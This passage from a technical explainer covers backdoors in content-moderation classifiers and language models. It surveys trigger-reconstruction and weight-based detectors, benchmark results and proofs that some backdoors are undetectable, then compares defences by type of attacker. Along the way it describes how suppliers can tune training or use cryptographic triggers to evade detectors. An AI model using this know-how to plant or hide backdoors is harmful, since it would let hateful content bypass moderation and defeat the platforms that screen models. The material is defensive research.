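A buyer who has the weights can use the gradient to search for the trigger instead of guessing. The gradient shows which small changes to an input would move the model's answer towards "allowed". In the toy classifier, the buyer would look for the most negative weight and find the rare token's −5.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), developed an early version for image classifiers. It requires the weights and a set of correctly labelled images. The method relies on the fact that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target label, so a small patch can move any image there, while reaching another label usually takes a much larger change. It has three steps:

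1. Pick a label and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to images of everything else.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Check whether one label's pattern is much smaller than the others. If so, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the pattern approximates the trigger.

In the first step, each altered image is a mixture of the original and the pattern:

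altered image = (1 − *m*) × original + *m* × pattern

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the pattern shows there. The search adjusts the mask and the pattern together to make the model output the target label while keeping the mask small.

The third step uses an anomaly index, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes:

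anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the patterns for five labels cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the index for the 20-pixel pattern is 80 ÷ (1.4826 × 10), or about 5.4. The usual rule treats anything above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

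This rule can't work on a classifier with only two labels, "allowed" and "forbidden". The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are the same distance from it and the index is always 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.4826), however small the trigger is. Wang, Yao and colleagues also assume that most labels are unaffected, which isn't true if one of two is the target. The buyer of a two-label classifier would have to compare the pattern's size with the sizes found for similar models known to be clean.

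Some small patterns have nothing to do with an attack. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a reconstructed trigger that looked like an aeroplane and made the model output "aeroplane". In moderation, a search for triggers that make the model label harmless posts "forbidden" would quickly find slurs, which should have that effect. A search for triggers that make it label hateful posts "allowed" should give fewer false alarms, because few words should make a hateful post acceptable.

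Reconstruction can also miss real backdoors. In *BadEncoder* (2021), the attacker planted a backdoor in a general image model, and classifiers built on that model inherited it. These classifiers all had anomaly indices below 2. A buyer who fine-tunes someone else's general model could likewise inherit a backdoor that reconstruction misses.

Even a successful reconstruction may be hard to interpret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes a competition in which 100 people tried to recognise reconstructed image triggers from a list of eight options. With the programme's own tool, 92% recognised a small picture of a clownfish, but only 5% recognised a texture of elephant skin, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

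Text requires a different search because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the search adjusts those numbers until inserting them into clean posts produces the target label. It then looks for real tokens with similar embeddings. If no real token is close, the search may have found a pattern that nobody could type.

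### Training a classifier to recognise backdoored models

Another kind of detector is a classifier that predicts from a model's weights whether the model has a backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested one based on the winning entry in a detection competition. They trained 100 language models, half of them with backdoors, and recorded the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of the weights in each layer. They used 80 of the models to train the classifier on these numbers and the other 20 to adjust it. To build this detector, a buyer would need enough data and computing power to train all 100 models.

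Yan and colleagues first tried this detector and two reconstruction methods for text, PICCOLO and DBS, on 140 sentiment classifiers from the TrojAI programme, half of which had backdoors.

| Detector | Clean models cleared | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Classifier trained on models | 100% | 69% |

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloadable models have backdoors. At PICCOLO's rates, a buyer who tested them all would flag about 8 of the 10, along with about 40 clean models, so only about one in six flagged models would have a backdoor. Of the models that passed, about 0.2% would have a backdoor, compared with 1% of the original 1,000. The test would therefore be useful if it worked as well on these models as on the benchmark.

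Yan and colleagues then showed that this condition can easily fail. They planted new backdoors in the RoBERTa model, using film reviews and a hate-speech dataset, and varied the intensity of the training. Moderate training used a poisoning rate of 3% and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Aggressive training kept that poisoning rate but used five times the learning rate and ran for 200 passes through the data. Conservative training used a poisoning rate of 0.5% and half the moderate learning rate, and also stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time.

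Changing the training strength cut the accuracy of the detector trained on models from 100% to 0% on the hate-speech backdoors. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, aggressive and conservative training each made backdoors harder to find in 12. Conservative training hid them better from PICCOLO, and aggressive training hid them better from the other two detectors. Neither change weakened the attack much. On hate speech, accuracy on clean posts stayed at 94–95%, and the triggers still worked 78–91% of the time after conservative training and every time after aggressive training.

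Aggressive and conservative training avoid detection in different ways. Aggressive training changes the weights so much that the model no longer resembles the backdoored models the detector was trained on. It also makes the model respond to the exact trigger but not to similar inputs, so the gradient gives little guidance until the search is very close to the trigger. After conservative training, the search can still get close, but the model favors the target label less strongly, so the candidate doesn't qualify as a trigger.

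A supplier can choose any of these settings, but a data poisoner can make training more conservative only by using fewer poisoned examples. A detector trained on models with ordinary settings therefore has a better chance of finding a backdoor that an honest supplier picked up from poisoned data than one the supplier planted. Detection can still fail with ordinary settings, since PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors in the film-review models.

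### Newer detectors for open-weight models

Several detectors from 2026 look for backdoors in current types of language model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) examine LoRA adapters, which are small files of changes to a larger model's weights. They calculate 20 numbers from each adapter and use them to train a simple classifier to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones. The classifier correctly sorted every test adapter for three families of models without running the models. This makes it practical for screening thousands of files, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest it could do much worse on adapters from a supplier who trains differently.

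Microsoft's scanner doesn't need examples of backdoored models. It prompts a language model with the special tokens that normally structure a conversation, which can make the model repeat parts of its training data. Backdoored models tend to repeat the poisoned examples in particular, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings from this text and ranks them by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random.

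Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low rate of false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, which suits moderation because the attacker nearly always wants "allowed". However, a moderation model that answers in one word already has very predictable output, so the loss of randomness may be a weaker signal. A BERT-style classifier can't repeat its training data because it doesn't generate text. Microsoft hasn't yet tested the scanner on models that also process images, such as meme detectors.

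The scanner has more trouble with variable behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that when the trigger made a model write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's basic premise on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

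*BackFlush* (2026) uses the finding that a model with a backdoor learns a new one more easily than a clean model does. The buyer makes up a trigger, starts to train it into both the suspect model and a clean version of it, and compares their initial losses. A clean version is often unavailable for models from public sites.

Another method tries to make a language model name its own trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, found that poisoned models couldn't do this at first. They retrained a model on its original training examples, including the poisoned ones, with questions and answers reversed. They then rewarded it for guesses that were short and that made it misbehave when added to harmful requests, and it abruptly began to name the trigger correctly. A model provider checking its own work may have the original training data, but a buyer usually doesn't.

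Reese and colleagues summarise the TrojAI programme's results more pessimistically. Methods that inspect weights worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and much less well on large ones. Trigger reconstruction did better as models grew, but required more computing power. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. One of the programme's language-model rounds also favoured the detectors, because the official set included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, which are probably easier to notice than weaker ones.

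### What ToxScreen found

*ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, is the most relevant large test for someone who downloads a moderation model. It contains about 800 backdoored models built from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison.

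The backdoors are meant to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, make its answers negative in tone, make it criticise one particular person, or make it label harmful requests as safe. The triggers include a single token, a longer phrase, a group of related names, and a style of writing. In the attacks on a particular person, the trigger is a mention of that person, so there is no odd token to find. Poisoning rates were 1%, 5% or 10%.

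General ability tests would not have exposed most of these backdoors, since average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching clean models. Scores on one truthfulness test shifted by up to 10%, but a buyer would struggle to use this without a matching clean model for comparison.

The simplest search was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. This takes about 3.6 million queries per model. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They instead found other strings that made the models misbehave, similar to those people use to get around the safety rules of models without backdoors.

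The token search had two advantages a buyer wouldn't have. The researchers made sure the trigger was on the list, and they put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would miss a single-token trigger about four times out of five. Searching the entire vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million queries, which is still feasible, but the search would have to try more than one position if the model is sensitive to where the trigger appears.

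The search fails when a model is too easy to fool. On the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens also fooled the model. The real trigger ranked first, but a buyer who didn't know it would have had more than 23,000 suspects and no good reason to choose the right one. On the OLMo-3-7B classifier, other tokens worked better than the trigger, which ranked 23rd. The claim in the paper's summary that the search finds the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is too generous if other tokens are just as effective.

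Such a model is suspicious even if the buyer never identifies the trigger. Adding each of ten random words separately to 200 harmful posts that the classifier correctly flags would take 2,000 queries and would almost certainly reveal that something was wrong. The buyer could reject the model for that reason alone, whether the cause was an attack or careless training.

To separate planted triggers from other strings that cause misbehaviour, the researchers measured how each candidate changed the link between the input and the weights responsible for the behaviour. Planted triggers usually weakened this link more than the other strings did, so the researchers could rule out most of the others. But they describe this method for refusals and negative answers, not for "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so it isn't clear that it would help with a moderation classifier.

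The researchers also tried to hide backdoors by training models to behave internally like clean ones whenever the trigger was absent. This reduced the average success rate of the attack on refusals from 39% to 9%. Attacks on tone still succeeded about 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training had damaged. A supplier may therefore have to weaken some backdoors to hide them, but the researchers didn't try this with safety labels.

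### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Their definition compares how often a test flags a clean model and a backdoored one:

| P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags the clean model) | ≤ a negligible amount

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. If an efficient test flags 5% of clean models, it also flags about 5% of backdoored ones, so a buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

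"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, one of which concerns buyers who can only query the model. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier without these buyers being able to detect it. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even a buyer who can query both the original model and the altered one can't feasibly find any input on which they differ. Seeing some inputs with valid triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

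The other result covers buyers who can inspect everything, including the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of network in which a layer of random numbers is followed by a single trained layer. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network, assuming instead that it is hard to find a certain kind of hidden pattern in noisy data.

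These results mean that a buyer can't treat a passed test as proof that an untrusted supplier's model is clean. If the proofs' assumptions are correct, no future detector can find the backdoors they describe. But the results don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has put an undetectable one in a moderation model.

The result for buyers with full access covers networks with one layer of random features, whereas real moderation models, such as those built on BERT or current language models, have many layers, and training adjusts all or most of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Their signature method works with any classifier, but they didn't try to hide the part that checks signatures from someone who inspects the model, so a buyer who expected a standard architecture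 might notice it.

Image compression or text normalisation could also easily destroy a signature, because it depends on exact input values. The researchers note that a supplier could use error correction to make the trigger tolerate some changes, but the supplier would have to anticipate how the platform processes each post.

### Why poisoned data is different

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the attacker is a supplier, and they think data poisoning probably can't produce backdoors that are undetectable in their sense. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. An attacker can plant a backdoor this way only if training on a set of labelled examples can teach the model the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. A defender with the same number of similar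 examples can then run the same training and learn the rule too.

Kaneko compared how well an attacker's and a defender's models recognise triggers, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists were triggers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85–93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. For three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words, the two sides' average accuracies differed by no more than 2 percentage points.

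The defender in this theorem already has labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer examining an unfamiliar model lacks. A platform might collect some after an attack, but by then the harmful posts have been through the classifier. Kaneko therefore tried to produce examples without knowing the rule, using PICCOLO to suggest likely triggers and checking how the backdoored model responded to them. When the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, this worked with somewhat more examples, but it usually failed with ten. The search relied on knowing exactly what output the attacker wanted, but the buyer of a moderation model can usually guess that it is "allowed".

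## Which defences work against which attacker?

Since testing can't prove that a model is clean, a platform also needs defences that work when nobody knows whether there is a backdoor. Each takes away something the attacker needs: a way into the training data, a trigger that reaches the classifier intact, a backdoor that stays in the weights, or the chance to use it unnoticed. But carefully controlling the platform's training data doesn't remove a backdoor that a supplier has already put in the model.

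### Keeping poisoned examples out

A record of origin lists where each training example came from, when the platform collected it, who labelled it and which versions of the classifier trained on it. The record helps the platform respond to poisoning but doesn't prevent it. If a labeller turns out to be dishonest, or a stranger has bought a domain that a dataset links to, the platform can remove everything from that source and retrain. Without the record, it would have to search the data for a trigger it may not recognise.

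Removing near-duplicates stops the simplest attacks, which repeat one poisoned post. In the toy classifier, 29 copies of a poisoned post bring the rare token's weight down to −2. If the platform keeps only one copy, the weight falls by less than 0.1 in each pass through the data. An attacker can get around this by writing 29 different posts that contain the same token. The 85 poisoned memes in the Facebook experiment were different memes with the same small mark, so a duplicate filter would probably have kept them.

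Limits on each account's influence work best against an attacker with few accounts. In the earlier cost example, 1,000 accounts wrote 850 posts each, and 850 of those posts reached a reviewer. Suppose the platform accepts only one training example per account. The number falls less than one might expect, because random selection already spreads the examples over many accounts:

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^850) ≈ 573

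If each account can contribute only one example, an attacker with ten accounts can still contribute ten. The limit therefore needs to cover groups of accounts that seem to belong together, for instance because they share devices, although this will sometimes penalise ordinary users.

Independent relabelling, in which a second person labels the example without seeing the first label, works well against dirty-label poisoning. About 32 of the 85 Facebook memes were probably hateful but labelled non-hateful. If relabelling corrected 90% of those, about three would still train the detector to associate the trigger with "non-hateful", while 29 would train it to do the opposite. Correcting the labels is therefore better than deleting the examples. A small audit is much less useful, because rechecking a random 2% of the labels would miss all 32 about half the time (0.98^32 ≈ 0.52), and if it found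 one wrong label, that would look like an ordinary mistake.

Relabelling can't fix clean-label poisoning, because the labels are already right. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were unchanged. In the same study, five defences that compare the training data with a small trusted set all failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned.

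Han and colleagues' own method compares every training image with a small set that includes some known poisoned examples, and flags those that most resemble the poisoned ones. In tests of attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. It was the only defence tested that suppressed backdoors without discarding too much data. However, the tests used only ordinary photographs, and the method requires someone to find the first few poisoned examples. A platform that has already traced an attack to particular posts might have them.

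### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the damage each poisoned example can do once it is in the training data. The method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. An example's content determines its part, so adding one example changes only one model.

Suppose 250 models trained on clean data judge a harmful post that contains the trigger, and 180 vote "forbidden" while 70 vote "allowed". The guarantee assumes the worst, which is that a single poisoned example can take over a model completely. Each successful example then moves one vote:

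- After 54 poisoned examples, the vote is 126 to 124 and the platform still removes the post.
- After 55, it is 125 to 125, and the result depends on the rule for ties.

A platform that treats ties as "forbidden" would therefore be safe against 55. In general, the result can't change as long as

number of added examples < (winning votes − losing votes) ÷ 2

If an attacker added 85 poisoned memes, the original vote would have to be at least 211 to 39 for the guarantee to hold. But Wang and colleagues replaced existing memes. Levine and Feizi count a replacement as two changes, because it removes an example from one part and may add one to another. The 85 replacements could therefore affect 170 models, and even a unanimous vote of 250 could not guarantee the result. The platform would need a unanimous vote from at least 341 models, each trained on about 25 of the 8,500 Facebook memes.

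Models trained on so little data are usually inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, Levine and Feizi's vote was 70.2% accurate with 50 models and 55.7% accurate with 250. The larger vote also gave a weaker guarantee. For half of the test images, the result was safe against nine changes with 50 models but only five with 250, because the weaker models agreed less often. A vote of 180 to 70 would be unusually lopsided for those 250 models. Handwritten digits are much easier to classify, and 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy with a typical guarantee against 448 changes. Judging hateful memes is presumably closer in difficulty to classifying the photographs than the digits.

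*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested partition voting on 5,823 training posts labelled normal or toxic. Defending against the poisoning of 1% of them, or 58 posts, would require at least 116 models. The vote was both correct and guaranteed for only 12.4% of the test posts.

Their alternative divides the words, rather than the posts, into groups, and each model receives only the words in its own group. A one-word trigger can then take over only one model, however many posts contain it. This raised the guaranteed share to 62.3%, and to 60.1% when 10% of the posts were poisoned. The attacker's target label was "toxic", so these results concern protecting harmless posts from removal. With seven groups and 10% poisoning, the method correctly allowed 76% of harmless posts without a trigger, compared with 97% for an ordinary model. A model that is given only a seventh of the words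 in a post will also miss abuse that depends on how the words combine.

Voting with language models is possible but slow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) trained 500 small models to choose software tools, each on 100 examples. Half of the answers were guaranteed to withstand at least 249 poisoned examples out of 50,000, and accuracy was 67%. Unless the models ran in parallel, an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3.

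Voting may help even when there is far more poison than the guarantee covers. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data with an attack aimed at particular names and topics. With 20 models voting, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. They tested only general language models, not moderation classifiers.

The guarantee also depends on two conditions. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not already fool models trained on clean data, since voting doesn't stop ordinary evasion. The second condition concerns how the models are trained. If the platform fine-tunes all 250 from one downloaded model that contains a supplier's backdoor, they may all vote the same wrong way.

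### Changing the post before the classifier sees it

A platform can also try to destroy the trigger in the post. This is one of the few options for customers of a hosted service, who have no access to the training data or the weights. *SemPurify* (2026) describes a method for images that uses a tagging model to identify what an image contains, then restores the image, ideally without the trigger. For memes, the restored version would also have to keep every word of the caption.

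Even small, fixed normalisation steps can delete evidence of hate. For example, antisemitic users put triple brackets around names to mark people as Jewish, and stripping punctuation would leave only the name. Emojis and deliberate misspellings can carry meaning in the same way.

The platform can avoid some of this loss by scoring both the original and normalised versions of a post and using the higher score. The toy classifier assigns a harmful post with the rare token a 0.05 probability of harm. If normalisation removes the token, the probability is 0.88, and the platform flags the post. But this approach increases false alarms and doesn't help against a trigger that gets harmless posts removed. It is safer to have a person review posts whose two scores differ widely.

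Rewriting replaces the whole text, so it can affect triggers that consist of a phrase or a style. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) used a language model to rewrite training examples before fine-tuning. For each example, the method finds similar harmless texts in a trusted collection to guide the rewriting model. Across five backdoor attacks and four general language models, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless texts reduced it to 40.2%. In a timed test, the full method took 38.5% longer than fine-tuning without a defence.

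This method would be hard to apply to a moderation classifier, which needs examples of hate to learn from. Halloran and Bhatt steer harmful text towards harmless text. If the method makes a hateful post harmless but leaves it labelled "forbidden", the classifier learns to remove harmless posts. The rewriting model would instead have to preserve the insult and its target while changing everything else. Becker and colleagues' paraphrases showed that this is difficult, and many language models either refuse to write abuse or tone it down. Halloran and Bhatt didn't test a moderation classifier, so the effect on its accuracy is unknown.

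### Repairing the model

Pruning removes or weakens the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a method with three steps:

1. Search for short strings that make the model treat harmful requests as harmless.
2. Find the neurons whose activity changes most when those strings are present.
3. Multiply the weights of those neurons by a small number, such as 0.1.

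In the toy classifier, the last step would change the token's weight from −5 to −0.5, raising the harmful post's probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.82.

In tests on five language models with four kinds of backdoor, the method cut the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9%. Ordinary pruning cut it to 29.9% and safety fine-tuning to 22.6%. The method changed about 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept an average of 97% of their normal performance. After safety fine-tuning, 1.2% of attacks still succeeded on one model and 54.1% on another, so the 22.6% average would be a poor guide for a buyer.

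These were general chat models, and the backdoors stopped them from refusing harmful requests. The test also made the defence's task easier by keeping only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make that comparison. A version for moderation classifiers could search for strings that get harmful posts allowed, but nobody has shown that it would work equally well.

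Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports one test on models that process images and text, in which the attack success rate was 15% after pruning, 74.5% after filtering out suspicious training examples, and 91.5% after dropping examples at random.

Pruning did less well in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which attacks a model that finds documents for a search system. The researchers pruned 30% of the weights and then fine-tuned the model on 27,500 clean examples, but it still performed very differently with and without the trigger. They also planted a second backdoor and trained it away, hoping this would also remove the first. The first remained even though the second had completely disappeared.

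None of these repairs was tested on moderation. *Plato's Form* (2026), which proposes model repair as a service, includes text classification, but its datasets cover tasks such as film-review sentiment and grammar. The closest is the Neural Polarizer test on hateful memes, where the repair ruined accuracy on one of three datasets.

Fine-tuning on trusted data is still worth trying against a backdoor that came from poisoned examples, provided the data includes plenty of correctly labelled harmful posts. It is less reliable against a backdoor planted by the model's supplier. Both fine-tuning and pruning require access to the model's weights, so neither can be used on hosted models.

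### Checks while the classifier is running

A second classifier can catch what the first one misses, but it needs a different origin as well as a different design. Wang and colleagues' six detectors had different designs, but the trigger worked in all of them because they had been trained on the same poisoned examples. Two suppliers that train on the same popular public dataset could therefore unknowingly sell a platform the same backdoor. The platform should ask which datasets and base model each classifier used, and whether one was trained on the other's scores.

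Random human review of allowed posts is the only routine check that doesn't depend on a classifier's output, but a random sample seldom includes rare events. If a platform allows 10 million posts a day and reviewers read 5,000 of them, each post has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reviewed.

| Posts with the trigger per day | Chance that reviewers see at least one that day |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
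| 10,000 | 99% |

Random review would expose a spam campaign quickly, but could easily miss an attacker who uses the trigger only a few times. The platform is more likely to catch such an attacker if it also reviews posts that spread widely or that its two classifiers judge differently.

Query limits mainly affect the query-only attacker. Cerreta and Costa, who made an image classifier perform a different task, conclude that such attackers can't currently be countered effectively. That seems too pessimistic for a platform that hides its confidence scores and limits uploads, since their search used those scores and millions of queries. Their conclusion is more convincing for an open-weight model, which the attacker can query without limit on another computer. Query limits do almost nothing against someone who already has a working trigger, because they can use it in a single post.

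Retesting after updates can show that a model has changed. The platform keeps a fixed set of posts with their old scores, runs the posts through every new version, and investigates large differences. For a hosted model, the platform should repeat the tests on a schedule and send some of them from the account that handles live posts. Adding random words to some test posts would also catch a carelessly made backdoor.

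### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash proves, for practical purposes, that a downloaded model is the file the supplier published. A digital signature also shows who approved it. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone without the secret key changes even one weight, the check fails.

Neither shows how the model behaves, so a signed model can still contain a backdoor that the supplier planted or inherited. A signature also stops being useful if someone steals the signing key.

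A supplier could go further and sign a record of the data, code and settings it used. An auditor with access to all three could repeat the training and compare the result with the delivered file, which would expose any weights the supplier had edited afterwards. A match wouldn't prove the model is free of backdoors, because retraining would reproduce any that came from poisoned data. The auditor would also need to choose the random numbers used in training, or take them from a source the supplier can't influence, because a supplier can hide the kind of backdoor Goldwasser and colleagues described by tampering with those numbers alone.

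### Official guidance

Official advice focuses on the supply chain. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks recommends checking downloaded training data against published hashes and storing models in safe file formats. The agency's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) tells developers to check data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it. This guidance applies more directly to moderation models built on large language models than to older BERT-based classifiers, but the practice makes sense for both.

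*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand, recommends getting data from reliable sources, tracking its origin, and protecting it with checksums and digital signatures. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should publish hashes of the model components they release and document how they obtained public training data.

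This advice is sound against impostors and tampering with stored data. It does less about harmful examples that arrive through normal channels, such as users' posts, and a dishonest supplier could follow most of it and still plant a backdoor. A buyer can also ask for a contract that provides notice of updates, the option to stay on a tested version, and access to old versions during an investigation.

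### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pre-trained components. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as employment, education, policing and border control, but not ordinary content moderation, so Article 15 doesn't apply to most moderation classifiers. It could still apply to one that also performs a listed function, such as certain kinds of biometric categorisation.

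The Act has separate cybersecurity duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". A moderation classifier built on such a model might benefit indirectly, but the duties don't require the platform to check its own labelled posts for poison.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more directly relevant. Very large platforms have to undergo independent audits and to assess and reduce systemic risks, taking into account their moderation systems and deliberate manipulation of their services. That assessment could reasonably cover backdoors, although the Act doesn't mention data poisoning. The Act also requires many platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but a backdoored classifier could score well on these.

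### Defences by attacker

The table assumes that the platform runs the defence itself. "Insider" covers both labellers and engineers, and the entries say where the difference matters.

| Defence | Data poisoner | Query-only attacker | Insider | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Speed up the clean-up | No effect | Help trace a labeller; an engineer may be able to edit them | Help only if the supplier shares honest records |
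| Duplicate removal and account limits | Raise the cost | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Independent relabelling | Corrects wrong labels, not clean-label poisoning | No effect | Works against a labeller | No effect on a delivered model |
| Partition voting | Guarantees the result against a limited number of examples | No effect | Works against a labeller who changes few examples | No effect if the models share the supplier's backdoor |
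| Normalisation and rewriting | May destroy the trigger | May undo some disguises | May destroy the trigger | May destroy the trigger, unless the supplier planned for it |
| Pruning and fine-tuning on trusted data | Often weaken the backdoor | No effect | Often weaken a backdoor from poisoned data | Unreliable; impossible for a hosted model |
| Second classifier of different origin | Helps if it hasn't learned the trigger | Attacker has to fool both | Helps if the insider can't reach both | Helps if the suppliers and their data are independent |
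| Random review of allowed posts | Finds frequent use | Finds frequent evasion | Finds frequent use | Finds frequent use |
| Query limits and hidden scores | Little effect once the trigger works | Slow the search, except on an open-weight copy | Little effect | No effect |
| Retesting after updates | May reveal side effects | No effect | May reveal an altered model | May reveal changes to a hosted model |
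| Hashes and signatures | Stop changes to a dataset after its release | No effect | Reveal later tampering, unless the insider holds the key | Expose an impostor, not a dishonest supplier |
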